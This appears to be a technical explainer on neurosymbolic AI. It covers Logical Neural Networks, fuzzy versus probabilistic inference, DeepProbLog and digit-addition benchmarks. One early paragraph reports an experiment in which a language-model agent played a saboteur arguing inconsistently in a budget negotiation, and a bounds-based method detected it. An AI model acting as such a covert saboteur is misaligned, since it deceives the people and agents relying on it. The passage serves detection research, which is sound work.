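| False | At most 1 − α | At most 1 − α | [0, 0.05] |
| Unknown | At most 1 − α | At least α | [0, 1] |
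| Contradictory | Higher than the upper bound | Lower than the lower bound | [0.7, 0.4] |

Bounds such as [0.6, 0.7] fit none of these states, and Riegel and colleagues class them as "more true than not".

The unknown state lets LNN work with incomplete knowledge. Many databases and rule systems make the closed-world assumption, which treats every missing statement as false. If a medical record doesn't mention an allergy, such a system concludes that the patient has none. LNN makes the open-world assumption, so the statement that the patient has an allergy keeps the bounds [0, 1] until a fact or a rule narrows them.

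The two bounds can also come from separate evidence for and against a statement. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) extends LNN to modal logic, which deals with what must or may be true and with what different agents believe. In one experiment, six copies of a language model negotiated a budget, with one acting as a saboteur whose position was inconsistent. A separate model scored how far each remark supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair. The support score became the lower bound, and one minus the contradiction score became the upper bound, so an agent that argued strongly for both sides had contradictory bounds.

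When the saboteur changed sides openly, this method and a language model acting as judge both identified it in all 15 runs. When the saboteur drifted politely while an honest agent argued loudly, the method identified it in 12 of 15 runs and the judge in 3. Much of that difference may come from the scoring model, which measures whether a remark supports the claim and largely ignores tone.

### Weights and bias

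LNN can use several families of fuzzy operators. The standard version adds weights to the Łukasiewicz family, with a weight w for each input and a bias β for each connective:

- x and y: f(β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y))
- x or y: f(1 − β + w₁x + w₂y)
- if x then y: f(1 − β + w₁(1 − x) + w₂y)

The function f replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Each formula is therefore a weighted sum followed by an activation function, as in an ordinary neuron. If all the weights and the bias are 1, the formulas are the Łukasiewicz operators.

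A weight sets the importance of an input. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.5, then with both weights at 1, "x and y" has the truth degree 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Lowering the weight of y to 0.5 raises the result to 0.65, and lowering it to 0 removes the effect of y and gives 0.9. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating the input, so a weight of 2 on y gives the same result as "x and y and y".

The bias sets how hard the connective is to satisfy. With unit weights and a bias of 2, the formula for "and" becomes f(x + y), which is the formula for "or". Training the bias without restrictions can therefore turn one connective into another.

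### The upward and downward passes

Inference in LNN narrows the bounds in repeated passes over the syntax trees:

1. Set the starting bounds. Observed statements get the bounds that the data supports, rules usually start as completely true, and everything else starts at [0, 1].
2. In the upward pass, calculate the bounds of each connective from the bounds of its inputs, moving from the statements to the top of each tree.
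3. In the downward pass, calculate the bounds of each input from the bounds of its connective and of the other inputs, moving back down to the statements.
4. Whenever a neuron receives new bounds, keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.
5. Repeat the passes until the bounds stop changing by more than a small tolerance.

The downward pass applies the familiar inference rules of classical logic to truth degrees. With unit weights, they take these forms:

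| Known | Conclusion | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| x, and "if x then y" | y | L(y) ≥ L(x) + L(rule) − 1 |
| not y, and "if x then y" | not x | U(x) ≤ 1 + U(y) − L(rule) |
| not y, and "x or y" | x | L(x) ≥ L(or) − U(y) |
| x, and not "x and y" | not y | U(y) ≤ 1 + U(and) − L(x) |

Bounds are necessary here because a connective's output often doesn't determine its inputs. If "x or y" is completely true, x could have any truth degree, depending on y.

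In the chair example, suppose the lower bounds are 0.9 for chair(o1) and 0.95 for partOf(o2, o1), the upper bound for armRest(o2) is 0.1, and both rules are completely true. The network has no information about cushion(o2) or soft(o2). The upward pass gives the antecedent a lower bound of 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The downward pass then reaches a conclusion in three steps:

- cushion or armrest: at least 0.85 + 1 − 1 = 0.85
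- cushion: at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75
- soft, from the other rule: at least 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75

No training has taken place. In LTN, the same rule would only supply a gradient that raises the output of the cushion network.

### When the passes stop, and what they miss

Lower bounds can only rise and upper bounds can only fall, so the calculation can't oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that for propositional logic, with monotonic functions for negation, "or" and f, all the bounds come within any chosen distance ε of their final values in finite time. The proof uses the fact that the bounds must stay between 0 and 1. If a lower bound rose infinitely often by at least some fixed amount, it would eventually exceed 1.

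The theorem guarantees that the bounds come close to their final values, but they may never reach them. Suppose "if x then y" has a weight of 0.5 on x, "if y then x" has unit weights, and both rules are completely true. Each round gives x a new lower bound of 0.5 plus half the old one. The bound starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. After ten rounds it is within 0.001 of 1, but it never reaches 1. Sulc and Naddour point out that the argument from monotonic bounds proves only this kind of convergence, and that networks with cycles have no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

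The final bounds may also be wider than necessary. Riegel describes the passes as sound but not complete, meaning that they produce no false conclusions from the starting bounds but miss some true ones. Suppose "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" are completely true, and the network has no information about A, B or C separately. In classical logic C must be true, because at least one of A and B is true and either implies C. In Łukasiewicz logic C must be at least 0.5, because A and B add up to at least 1 and C is at least as true as each of them. The passes still leave C at [0, 1], because each step uses only the separate bounds of neighbouring neurons, which don't capture the fact that A and B can't both be false.

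Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020), in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, developed a system of inference that keeps such links. Its sentences can list the possible combinations of truth degrees for several formulas at once. They prove that no finite combination of separate statements about A and B can express "A or B has the truth degree 0.5" in Łukasiewicz logic, because infinitely many pairs of truth degrees add up to 0.5. The system has one axiom and six inference rules, covers essentially every logic with truth degrees between 0 and 1, and allows weights. It is complete, so every conclusion that follows from a finite set of sentences has a proof.

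For Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic, Fagin and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a conclusion follows. It uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. In the example, the smallest C that satisfies A + B ≥ 1, C ≥ A and C ≥ B is 0.5. But the number of linear programs can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas, and the general problem is co-NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist. Fagin and colleagues present their result as sound and complete inference for LNNs. It holds for the logic behind LNN, but the upward and downward passes, which take less computation, remain incomplete.

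### Contradictions as a training signal

Suppose x has a lower bound of 0.9 and "if x then y" has a lower bound of 0.8. With unit weights, y must be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the data gives y an upper bound of 0.4, its bounds are [0.7, 0.4], a contradiction of 0.3.

The same conflict appears at the other two neurons. The rule and the cap on y limit x to 0.6, which is 0.3 below its lower bound. The bounds on x and y limit the rule to 0.5, also 0.3 below its lower bound. The logic shows that the three pieces of information conflict, but not which is wrong.

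LNN uses these gaps in its loss:

loss = prediction error + sum over all neurons of max(0, L − U)

Teaching slides from Arizona State University (2023) describe the additional term as the number of inconsistencies, but Riegel and colleagues' formula adds up the sizes of the inconsistencies. The difference matters because a count changes in jumps and so gives no gradient.

Training can change the weights and biases, the bounds of the rules and the bounds of the facts. In the example, y's lower bound is (β − w₁(1 − L(x)) − (1 − L(rule))) / w₂, where w₁ is the weight of x and w₂ the weight of y. Any one of these changes removes the contradiction by itself:

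| Quantity | Old value | New value | Derivative of the contradiction at the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of the rule | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lower bound of x | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Upper bound of y | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Bias of the rule | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Weight of y in the rule | 1 | 1.75 | −0.7 |
| Weight of x in the rule | 1 | 4 | −0.1 |

Gradient descent adjusts every quantity that the user allows it to change, in proportion to these derivatives. A user who trusts the measurements can fix the bounds of the facts, so that gradient descent changes only the rule. The weight of x has little effect because it multiplies the distance of x from 1, and x is already almost completely true.

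A network in which every statement is unknown has no contradictions, so training needs a goal beyond removing them. In a test on smokers and their friends, Riegel and colleagues therefore also rewarded tight bounds and agreement with the original facts.

Contradictions can also spread during inference, since later steps use the crossed bounds as input. One option that Riegel and colleagues describe is to stop the passes at the first contradiction and update the parameters before continuing.

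The contradiction term also lets a user penalise unwanted behaviour by adding a formula that becomes contradictory whenever the behaviour occurs. That formula's parameters have to stay fixed, because training could otherwise remove the penalty by weakening the formula.

### Keeping an "and" neuron an "and"

LNN preserves each connective during training by constraining the weights and bias. An "and" neuron has to meet two conditions:

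- If every input is at least α, the output must be at least α: β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ α.
- If any input is at most 1 − α, the output must be at most 1 − α: β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every input i.

"Or" neurons have the same conditions with true and false swapped, and the arrow counts as an "or" with its antecedent negated. If every input to the network is clearly true or clearly false, every neuron's output is also clearly true or false and agrees with classical logic.

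Unit weights and a bias of 1 meet both conditions when α = 1 but not when α = 0.9, because two inputs of 0.9 produce 0.8, which is too low to count as true. Weights of 1.2 and a bias of 1.15 meet the conditions at α = 0.9, since two inputs of 0.9 then produce 0.91, while inputs of 0.1 and 1 produce 0.07. The conditions can be met only if α is greater than n / (n + 1), where n is the number of inputs, so a connective with ten inputs needs an α above 0.909.

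The conditions also rule out one of the repairs in the table above, lowering the rule's bias to 0.7, because "if x then y" would then have a truth degree of 0.3 when x is completely true and y is completely false. Raising the weight of y to 1.75 is allowed with α = 1.

No weight can fall to zero, so training can't remove an irrelevant input. Riegel and colleagues add a slack variable for each input that lets it break its condition. A penalty on the product of each slack and its weight pushes one of them toward zero. But they note that an ordinary neural network is the special case in which the slacks are large, so every neuron is a readable logic gate only while the slacks stay small.

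Satisfying the conditions also requires a special optimisation method, such as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Riegel and colleagues also note that this version's activation function is flat at 0 and 1, so it gives no gradient there, and that the bias is hard to interpret and can encourage overfitting.

### Tailored activation functions

Their alternative is to leave the weights free, apart from keeping them non-negative, and adjust the activation function to them. An "or" neuron calculates the weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function made of straight lines between four points:

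| Weighted sum | Output | Inputs that produce this sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All completely false |
| (1 − α) × sum of the weights | 1 − α | All just low enough to count as false |
| α × largest weight | α | The input with the largest weight just true, the rest completely false |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | All completely true |

The points move with the weights, so the neuron remains an "or" with no further conditions on its weights, as long as α is high enough to keep the points in order. If α is below 1, the slope is positive everywhere, so there is always a gradient. If all the weights but one fall to zero, the neuron outputs the remaining input unchanged.

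This function guarantees classical results for classical inputs only if the weights are equal, although Riegel and colleagues state the guarantee without this condition. For example, an "or" neuron with weights of 1 and 0.5 and α = 0.8 outputs 0.86, which counts as true, if only the input with the larger weight is completely true. If only the other input is completely true, the neuron outputs 0.44, which counts as neither true nor false. Riegel and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the paper's supplement and consider it desirable, because an input with a low weight should have less influence.

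Tailored neurons complicate the downward pass, because a tailored "and" neuron outputs exactly 0 only if every input is 0. Running the function backwards from a false "x and y" would therefore make both inputs false, even if x is known to be true. To avoid this, Riegel and colleagues also calculate the bound with a logical formula and use the looser of the two results.

### Bounds on probabilities

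Truth bounds are not in general bounds on probabilities, but Riegel and colleagues describe a variant in which they are. It uses different functions for the lower and the upper bound:

| Formula | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | max(0, L(x) + L(y) − 1) | min(U(x), U(y)) |
| x or y | max(L(x), L(y)) | min(1, U(x) + U(y)) |

If rain has a probability of 0.6 and wind a probability of 0.7, "rain and wind" has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It is 0.3 if the two overlap as little as possible and 0.6 if it is always windy when it rains. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.42, but the variant doesn't assume independence.

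Riegel and colleagues prove that the final bounds for each formula contain every probability it could have under a distribution consistent with the starting bounds, provided at least one such distribution exists. The bounds are therefore valid, but can be wider than necessary. If A has a probability of 0.5, the variant gives "A and not A" bounds of [0, 0.5], although its probability is 0. As in the example with A, B and C, the calculation does not account for the connection between the two inputs. According to Riegel, the bounds are as tight as possible when the graph of formulas has no cycles. "A and not A" creates a cycle because both inputs of the "and" neuron lead back to A.

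### Rules with variables

For first-order rules, each neuron stores a table with one row of bounds for each instantiation. The table for friend(x, y) has a row for each pair of people, and a missing row counts as unknown. "For all" takes the minimum over the rows and "there exists" takes the maximum, so a single false instance makes a universal rule false. With LTN's generalised mean, a false instance would only lower the rule's truth degree.

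The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because inference can keep adding new instantiations. Riegel and colleagues give the example of a successor function, which produces a new number from every number. The 2020 version of LNN avoids this problem because it doesn't accept functions, but that limits how it can use "there exists". From "everyone has a parent", a full first-order system can introduce a new object as Alice's parent and reason about it, but this requires a function that assigns a parent to each person.

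That version has no equality either. It makes the unique-names assumption, that different names always refer to different objects. IBM's *LNN structure*, part of the documentation for its open-source library, lists the operations as "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for all" and "there exists", and also guarantees convergence only for propositional logic.

Evans and Blanco (2022), in *Extending Logical Neural Networks Using First-Order Theories*, added equality to their own copy of the library without changing the neurons. They treat "equals" as an ordinary predicate and add axioms stating that everything equals itself, that equality works in both directions, and that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. For every predicate, a further axiom lets equal objects replace one another. In their example, Aggie is a dog and Fruton is another name for Aggie, so the network can prove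 that Fruton is a dog. The drawback is the number of instantiations, since the axiom about three objects has a million of them for 100 names.

In theory, LNNs can handle functions in a similar way. "Alice's mother is a doctor" becomes "there exists an x such that x is Alice's mother and x is a doctor", together with a rule that nobody has two mothers. Evans and Blanco implemented only equality. Their translation also adds a "there exists" for each function, and the 2020 downward pass only partly handles that quantifier.

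Badia, Fagin and Noguera (2022) extended the work of Fagin and colleagues from propositional to first-order logic in *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics*. They proved completeness both for a fixed set of objects and for sets that can vary. Like the propositional result, this result is about the logic and doesn't make the network's passes complete.

### Learning the rules themselves

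LNN can also learn which parts of a user-supplied formula matter. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024, hereafter *Three Pathways*) gives a small example. The starting formula for a day's weather is "cold and rainy", and the examples include a day that is cold and dry. With unit weights, the formula has a truth degree of 0 on that day. Lowering the weight of "rainy" to 0 raises the truth degree to 1, leaving only "cold" in the formula. A user can therefore start with a template that includes every feature and let training find the ones to ignore.

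In *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues use this ability to learn rules from noisy data. They argue that earlier systems either used fuzzy operators without parameters, which limited how well the rules could fit the data, or were only loosely based on logic, which made the learned rules hard to interpret. LNN's connectives have trainable weights but stay close to classical logic. Riegel reports that, on a small dataset about countries, the learned rule was simpler and closer to the true one than the rules from four other systems, though the comparison was qualitative. The user still has to provide the templates that determine which rules the system can find.

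### Łukasiewicz networks with exact formulas

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* works in the opposite direction from LNN. The network starts without formulas, and training has to turn its neurons into connectives. The method relies on an exact match between neurons and Łukasiewicz logic. Suppose a neuron adds its weighted inputs and a bias, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and has only weights of −1, 0 or +1. If p weights are +1 and n are −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the neuron an "and" and a bias of n makes it an "or", with the negatively weighted inputs negated. For example, weights of −1 on x and +1 on y with a bias of 1 give 1 − x + y, capped at 1, which is the Łukasiewicz "if x then y".

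An input to such a neuron either counts fully or has no effect, so the formula contains no fractional weights. This makes it easier to read than an LNN formula, in which the importance of each input is a matter of degree. But training now has to move continuous weights to whole numbers, a process the paper calls crystallisation. It compares three methods on six datasets, with ten trials on each:

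- Straight-through estimation uses rounded weights to calculate outputs but applies the updates to a continuous copy. It crystallised the weights in every trial and had the best overall accuracy.
- The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, found exact formulas in fewer than ten steps on well-structured problems but doesn't guarantee whole-number weights.
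- Proximal regularisation pulls the weights towards whole numbers during training. It crystallised them consistently but failed on datasets with dense features.

The paper also extends the method to deeper networks by adding shortcuts that carry a block's input past its inner layers. The neuron that combines the shortcut with the block's output has two weights of +1, so it is an "and" if its bias is −1 and an "or" if its bias is 0, whatever the inner layers compute.

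The inner neurons have no such guarantee, and whole-number weights don't always produce a simple connective. With three weights of +1 and a bias of −1, a neuron is true when at least two of its inputs are true, which is neither "and" nor "or". In such cases the method approximates the neuron by searching for the closest formula it can build from pairs of inputs.

On MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about classifying robots, the network produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each term stands for a feature of the robot. The formula classified 97.2% of the cases correctly. It describes exactly what the network computes, but it misses part of the rule behind the data, which also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword.

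## The probabilistic alternative: how likely is the rule to hold?

An output of 0.5 for "o2 is a cushion" can mean either that o2 is moderately cushion-like, or that o2 definitely is or isn't a cushion and the output reflects uncertainty about which. For objects in photographs, the second reading is usually more natural. Probabilistic methods adopt it by treating the output as the probability that the statement is true, and training raises the probability that the rule holds. *DeepProbLog* (2018) applies this idea to logic programs. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies it to constraints on a network's outputs.

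### Adding up the worlds

A possible world assigns true or false to every basic statement. The chair rule for objects o1 and o2 contains four basic statements, so it has 16 worlds. If the statements are independent, the probability of a world is a product with one factor for each statement: p if the statement is true in that world and 1 − p if it is false. The probability of the rule is the total for the worlds in which it is true:

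P(rule) = sum over all worlds ω of P(ω) × (1 if the rule is true in ω, otherwise 0)

Logicians call a world that makes a formula true a model of it, so this sum is a weighted model count.

The chair rule is false in only one world, where o1 is a chair and o2 is a part of it but neither a cushion nor an armrest. With the outputs from the earlier example, that world has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.385, which leaves 0.615 for the rule. The product operators gave the same number. They always agree with the probability when each basic statement occurs only once in a formula, but not in general when a statement occurs twice:

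| Formula, with a = 0.5 | Product truth degree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A or not A | 0.75 | 1 |

The product operators treat repeated occurrences of A as independent events. "A and A" is equivalent to "A", but its truth degree is a² instead of a, so a rule's truth degree can depend on how the user writes it. "A or not A" is true in every world and carries no information, but its truth degree is 1 − a + a², which has the derivative 2a − 1. Training on it would raise an output of 0.8 and lower an output of 0.3, making the network more confident in whatever it already favoured. The probability of "A or not A" is 1 for every value of a, so it gives no gradient.

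Rules that people actually write have the same problem. Suppose a crab must be blue or orange but not both, and the network outputs 0.8 for blue and 0.6 for orange. The probability of exactly one colour is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The rule written as "(blue or orange) and not (blue and orange)" has a product truth degree of 0.92 × 0.52 = 0.48. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.44 = 0.82, and is the same for every equivalent way of writing the rule.

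The discrepancy can be enormous. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) uses the product operators to estimate the number of valid 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, which is actually 288. With one variable for each cell, there are 56 rules, each requiring two cells to differ, and each holds with probability 3/4 in a random grid. Multiplying these probabilities together and by the 4¹⁶ possible grids gives an estimate of 4¹⁶ × (3/4)⁵⁶, or about 433. If yes-or-no statements such as "cell 1 contains a 3" replace the variables, the same puzzle needs 336 rules, and the estimate falls to 7 × 10⁻²².

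Unlike LTN's satisfaction levels, a probability also doesn't depend on the choice of t-norm or exponent, but calculating a single value requires an assumption about how the basic statements are related. DeepProbLog assumes they are independent given the network's input. LNN's variant with probability bounds avoids this assumption by giving an interval instead of a number. Some predicates are a matter of degree, with no yes-or-no fact for a probability to describe. For example, two documents can be fairly similar, and a predicted price can be nearly equal to the actual one.

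### From a logic program to a circuit

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains the calculation with a burglar alarm. An earthquake has a probability of 0.2 and a burglary 0.1, and either sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she does. She therefore calls in three kinds of world:

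- earthquake only: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09
- burglary only: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04
- both: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01

The probability that she calls is 0.14. Listing the worlds becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, so ProbLog takes four steps instead:

1. Keep only the facts and rules that matter to the question, with particular objects in place of the variables.
2. Rewrite them as one formula without variables.
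3. Compile the formula into a circuit in which the alternatives of every "or" exclude one another.
4. Replace each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication.

The third step prevents double counting. "Earthquake or burglary" can be rewritten as "earthquake, or burglary without an earthquake", which has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.14 again. The same circuit also provides the derivatives, 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary.

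DeepProbLog changes only the source of some probabilities. In a program that reads digits, a network with a softmax layer supplies the probabilities that an image shows a 0, a 1 and so on. Training backpropagates the derivatives from the circuit into the network. For examples that should be true, the loss is the average of −log P, so DeepProbLog and semantic loss optimise the same kind of quantity.

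### One formula for both approaches

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, put the fuzzy and the probabilistic systems into one formula. An interpretation ω assigns a value to every symbol, and the value of a formula φ is

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

The logic function l measures how well φ holds in ω. The belief function b, which usually contains the neural network, gives the weight of ω. The measure m determines how the interpretations are added up. If there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is an ordinary sum.

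| System | Logic function | Belief function |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, semantic loss | 1 if φ is true in ω, otherwise 0 | A probability for each true-or-false world |
| LTN | Fuzzy truth degree of φ | All the weight on one interpretation, the network's outputs |
| NeuPSL | Łukasiewicz truth degree, in the usual case | A probability density over all fuzzy interpretations |

An example is the rule "if happy, then coffee or a publication". Suppose the network outputs 1 for happy and 0.5 for each of the other two. LTN, with Łukasiewicz operators, evaluates the rule once at these values and gets min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied. A probabilistic system sums over the four equally likely combinations of coffee and publication. The rule fails only when there is neither, so it holds with probability 0.75.

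De Smet and De Raedt define how such systems evaluate formulas but not how they learn. Their formula also doesn't directly cover finding the single most likely interpretation, which requires maximising instead of adding.

### The price of exactness

Defenders of fuzzy logic mainly reply that it takes less computation. A fuzzy system evaluates each connective of the instantiated formula once, so the work grows linearly with the formula's size. Exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Compilation moves much of the work into building the circuit, but the circuit can be exponentially large.

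A 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 810 pairs of cells that must differ, so a fuzzy system evaluates 810 simple expressions. But the exact probability is a sum over 9⁸¹ grids, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no existing compiler can build a circuit for these rules in reasonable time.

Training may not need an exact probability, however. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) points out that the aim is a useful gradient. It proves that approximating the gradient becomes tractable once the network's outputs approach 0 or 1. This result helps least at the start of training, when the outputs are still uncertain. The paper also proposes a gradient estimator that is correct on average.

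### Learning digits from their sums

The best-known comparison of the two approaches uses the task of adding handwritten digits. *DeepProbLog* introduced the task, and Badreddine and colleagues repeated it with LTN. Each training example consists of two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the sum of the two digits. The individual images are not labeled. For example, a Picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 come only with the label 11, which a 5 and a 6 would also have.

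LTN needs one axiom:

∀ matching (x, y, n) ∃ d₁, d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = n: digit(x, d₁) and digit(y, d₂)

Here "matching" stands for diagonal quantification, and the guard keeps only the digit pairs that add up to n. For n = 3, only (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) receive a gradient. The predicate "digit" is a convolutional network with a softmax layer. For two-digit numbers, the condition becomes 10d₁ + d₂ + 10d₃ + d₄ = n, and each example has four images.

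The plain network used for comparison has no rule. It takes all the images in an example and chooses among the 19 possible sums of two digits, or the 199 possible sums of two two-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test images.

| Method | Single digits, 30,000 examples | Single digits, 3,000 examples | Two-digit numbers, 15,000 examples | Two-digit numbers, 1,500 examples |
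|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.95 | 70.59 | 47.19 | 2.07 |
| LTN | 98.04 | 93.49 | 95.37 | 88.21 |
| DeepProbLog | 97.20 | 92.18 | 95.16 | 87.21 |

Both logical systems far outperform the plain network when examples are scarce. With 1,500 examples, the plain network has fewer than eight per possible sum, while the logical systems are given the rule for addition and only have to learn the ten digits. Their digit network can also be reused on new tasks. In the 2019 DeepProbLog paper, a network trained only on single-digit sums reached 93.36% on two-digit numbers without further training.

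The table doesn't show whether LTN is better than DeepProbLog. LTN got stuck at the start of training in about one run in five, so Badreddine and colleagues ran LTN and the plain network 15 times each and averaged the best 10 runs. This raises the average and hides the failures. They copied DeepProbLog's figures from its paper, which mentions no such selection. The plain network in the DeepProbLog paper also reached 78.32% with 3,000 single-digit examples, almost 8 points more than the one in the LTN paper. That difference is much larger than LTN's 1.3-point lead over DeepProbLog.

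(The score counts correct sums, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the network has given each digit its intended meaning.)

### Why the scores are so close

The two systems are more alike on this task than their logics suggest. The 2019 DeepProbLog paper gives an example with a sum of 1. The network assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 for the digit 0 and 0.1 for the digit 1. For the second image these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The sum can arise in two ways:

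P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

LTN's product operator gives the same two numbers, 0.48 and 0.02, as the truth degrees of "digit(x, d₁) and digit(y, d₂)". With p = 1, "there exists" is their ordinary average, 0.25. In general, if k pairs of digits add up to n, then

truth degree of the axiom for one example = P(sum = n) / k

(This leaves out the slight adjustment to the operators that keeps gradients stable.) The equation holds because the softmax layer makes the possible digits for an image mutually exclusive, so each pair of digits is a separate possibility and adding the products counts nothing twice. At p = 1, an LTN update for a single example therefore changes the network's weights in the same direction as a DeepProbLog update, and the two differ only in size.

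Dividing by k does affect how much each example counts. A sum of 0 has one possible digit pair and a sum of 9 has ten, so a network that classifies both images perfectly still gets a truth degree of only 0.1 for a sum of 9. The gradient for that example is also divided by ten. DeepProbLog's loss doesn't divide by k, and its logarithm gives more weight to examples whose correct sum currently has a low predicted probability.

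The equation explains only part of the similarity in scores, because the single-digit LTN runs started at p = 1 and moved gradually to p = 6. At p = 6, the truth degree in the example is 0.43, close to the 0.48 of the more probable pair. Training at that value concentrates on the most likely explanation of each sum instead of all of them. In the two-digit experiment, however, Badreddine and colleagues found that keeping p at 1 throughout also worked.

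### How far exact and approximate inference have come

Longer numbers show how much the cost of a rule depends on the way it is written. A sum of two 15-digit numbers can have up to 10¹⁵ matching pairs. LTN's axiom would need a truth degree for each of them, so evaluation that is linear in the size of the formula is no help when the formula itself is that large. People avoid the problem by adding column by column and carrying. For column k, with digits A and B, carry C and result Y:

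Aₖ + Bₖ + Cₖ₋₁ = Yₖ + 10Cₖ

Each column then has only 200 cases, 100 pairs of digits for each of the two possible incoming carries. A probabilistic system can pass the carry probabilities from one column to the next and still get the exact answer, with work that grows in proportion to the number of columns.

Exact systems without such a shortcut soon run out of time. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) allowed each method five seconds per training example. DeepProbLog needed 58 seconds for a pass through the data when adding two digits, and exceeded the limit when adding 16. DeepSoftLog, which has a hand-designed recursion for carries, could add 100-digit numbers and got 28.0% of the sums completely right. This is better than it sounds, because a network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time would read all 200 digits correctly in only 13% of cases. But Konathala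 and colleagues trained with full supervision, so these scores aren't comparable with results from training on sums alone.

*DPNL* (2026) uses only sums and bases its inference on DPLL, a classical search procedure for logical formulas. For numbers of two, three and four digits, its approximate version was about 91%, 87% and 82% accurate, within one point of exact inference. At four digits, exact inference took 6.1 seconds per example and the approximation took 0.67 seconds. Another version, which can stop at any time, took 0.27 seconds. MNIST's 60,000 training images make 7,500 four-digit examples, so one pass of exact inference, one example at a time, would take almost 13 hours. For numbers of three or more digits, *DPNL* was clearly more accurate than earlier approximate systems with the same training budget. *DeepProofLog* (2025) also reports faster training on digit addition, with an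 exact version about as accurate as existing exact systems.

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* examines which part of the calculation can best tolerate an error. It places product fuzzy logic at one extreme. This logic calculates the probability of each small rule separately and multiplies the results as though the rules shared no variables. An intermediate method, Semantic Strengthening, compiles groups of strongly connected rules exactly and assumes independence only between the groups.

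The paper's own method, APRICOT, keeps the connections but stores them approximately. It represents each rule as a tensor train, a chain of small tensors that together give the rule's value in any world. It multiplies the trains of rules that share variables and compresses the result to keep it from growing. If the compressed version of all the rules is within a distance ε of the exact one, the probability is off by at most ε, whereas the independence assumption has no comparable guarantee.

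Estimating the probability more accurately did not always make the trained network more accurate. The paper compared APRICOT with exact compilation and with the fuzzy approximation on six tasks. On the two Sudoku tasks and on judging whether all the objects in an artificial scene differ, every method that could run identified close to 99% of the digits or objects correctly. On addition, multiplication and counting the distinct kinds of object in a scene, the fuzzy version did much worse as the problems grew. APRICOT matched exact compilation where exact compilation was feasible, and still worked on larger problems.

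The likely reason is that the rules in the harder tasks share intermediate quantities, the carries, that no image shows. A fuzzy system that evaluates each column separately can treat the same carry as 1 in the units column and 0 in the tens column, so the label for the sum provides little information about the digits. The Sudoku rules compare the digits directly, without such quantities. Training could fail with either method. Nearly half of the fuzzy runs on arithmetic did not converge, and neither did three of ten APRICOT runs on one of the larger counting problems.

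Compression can introduce errors. On 9 × 9 Sudoku, some heavily compressed versions gave nearly the right number of valid grids but were poor at telling valid grids from invalid ones.

### Fuzzy rules inside a probability distribution

Neural Probabilistic Soft Logic (*NeuPSL*, Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by keeping truth degrees between 0 and 1 but defining a probability density over all the ways of assigning them. Each rule has a weight w and a penalty for falling short of complete truth in Łukasiewicz logic. Suppose the rule is "if image 1 shows a cat and image 2 shows the same animal, then image 2 shows a cat". If the first two statements have truth degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, the third must have at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 for the rule to be completely true. A value of 0.4 falls short by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3w, or 0.09w if the user chooses squared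 penalties.

The sum of all the penalties is the energy E, and the density is proportional to e^(−E). NeuPSL predicts by finding the truth degrees with the lowest energy. The energy is convex in these values, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the search doesn't require a sum over worlds. The result is the most probable assignment of truth degrees rather than the probability that a rule holds.

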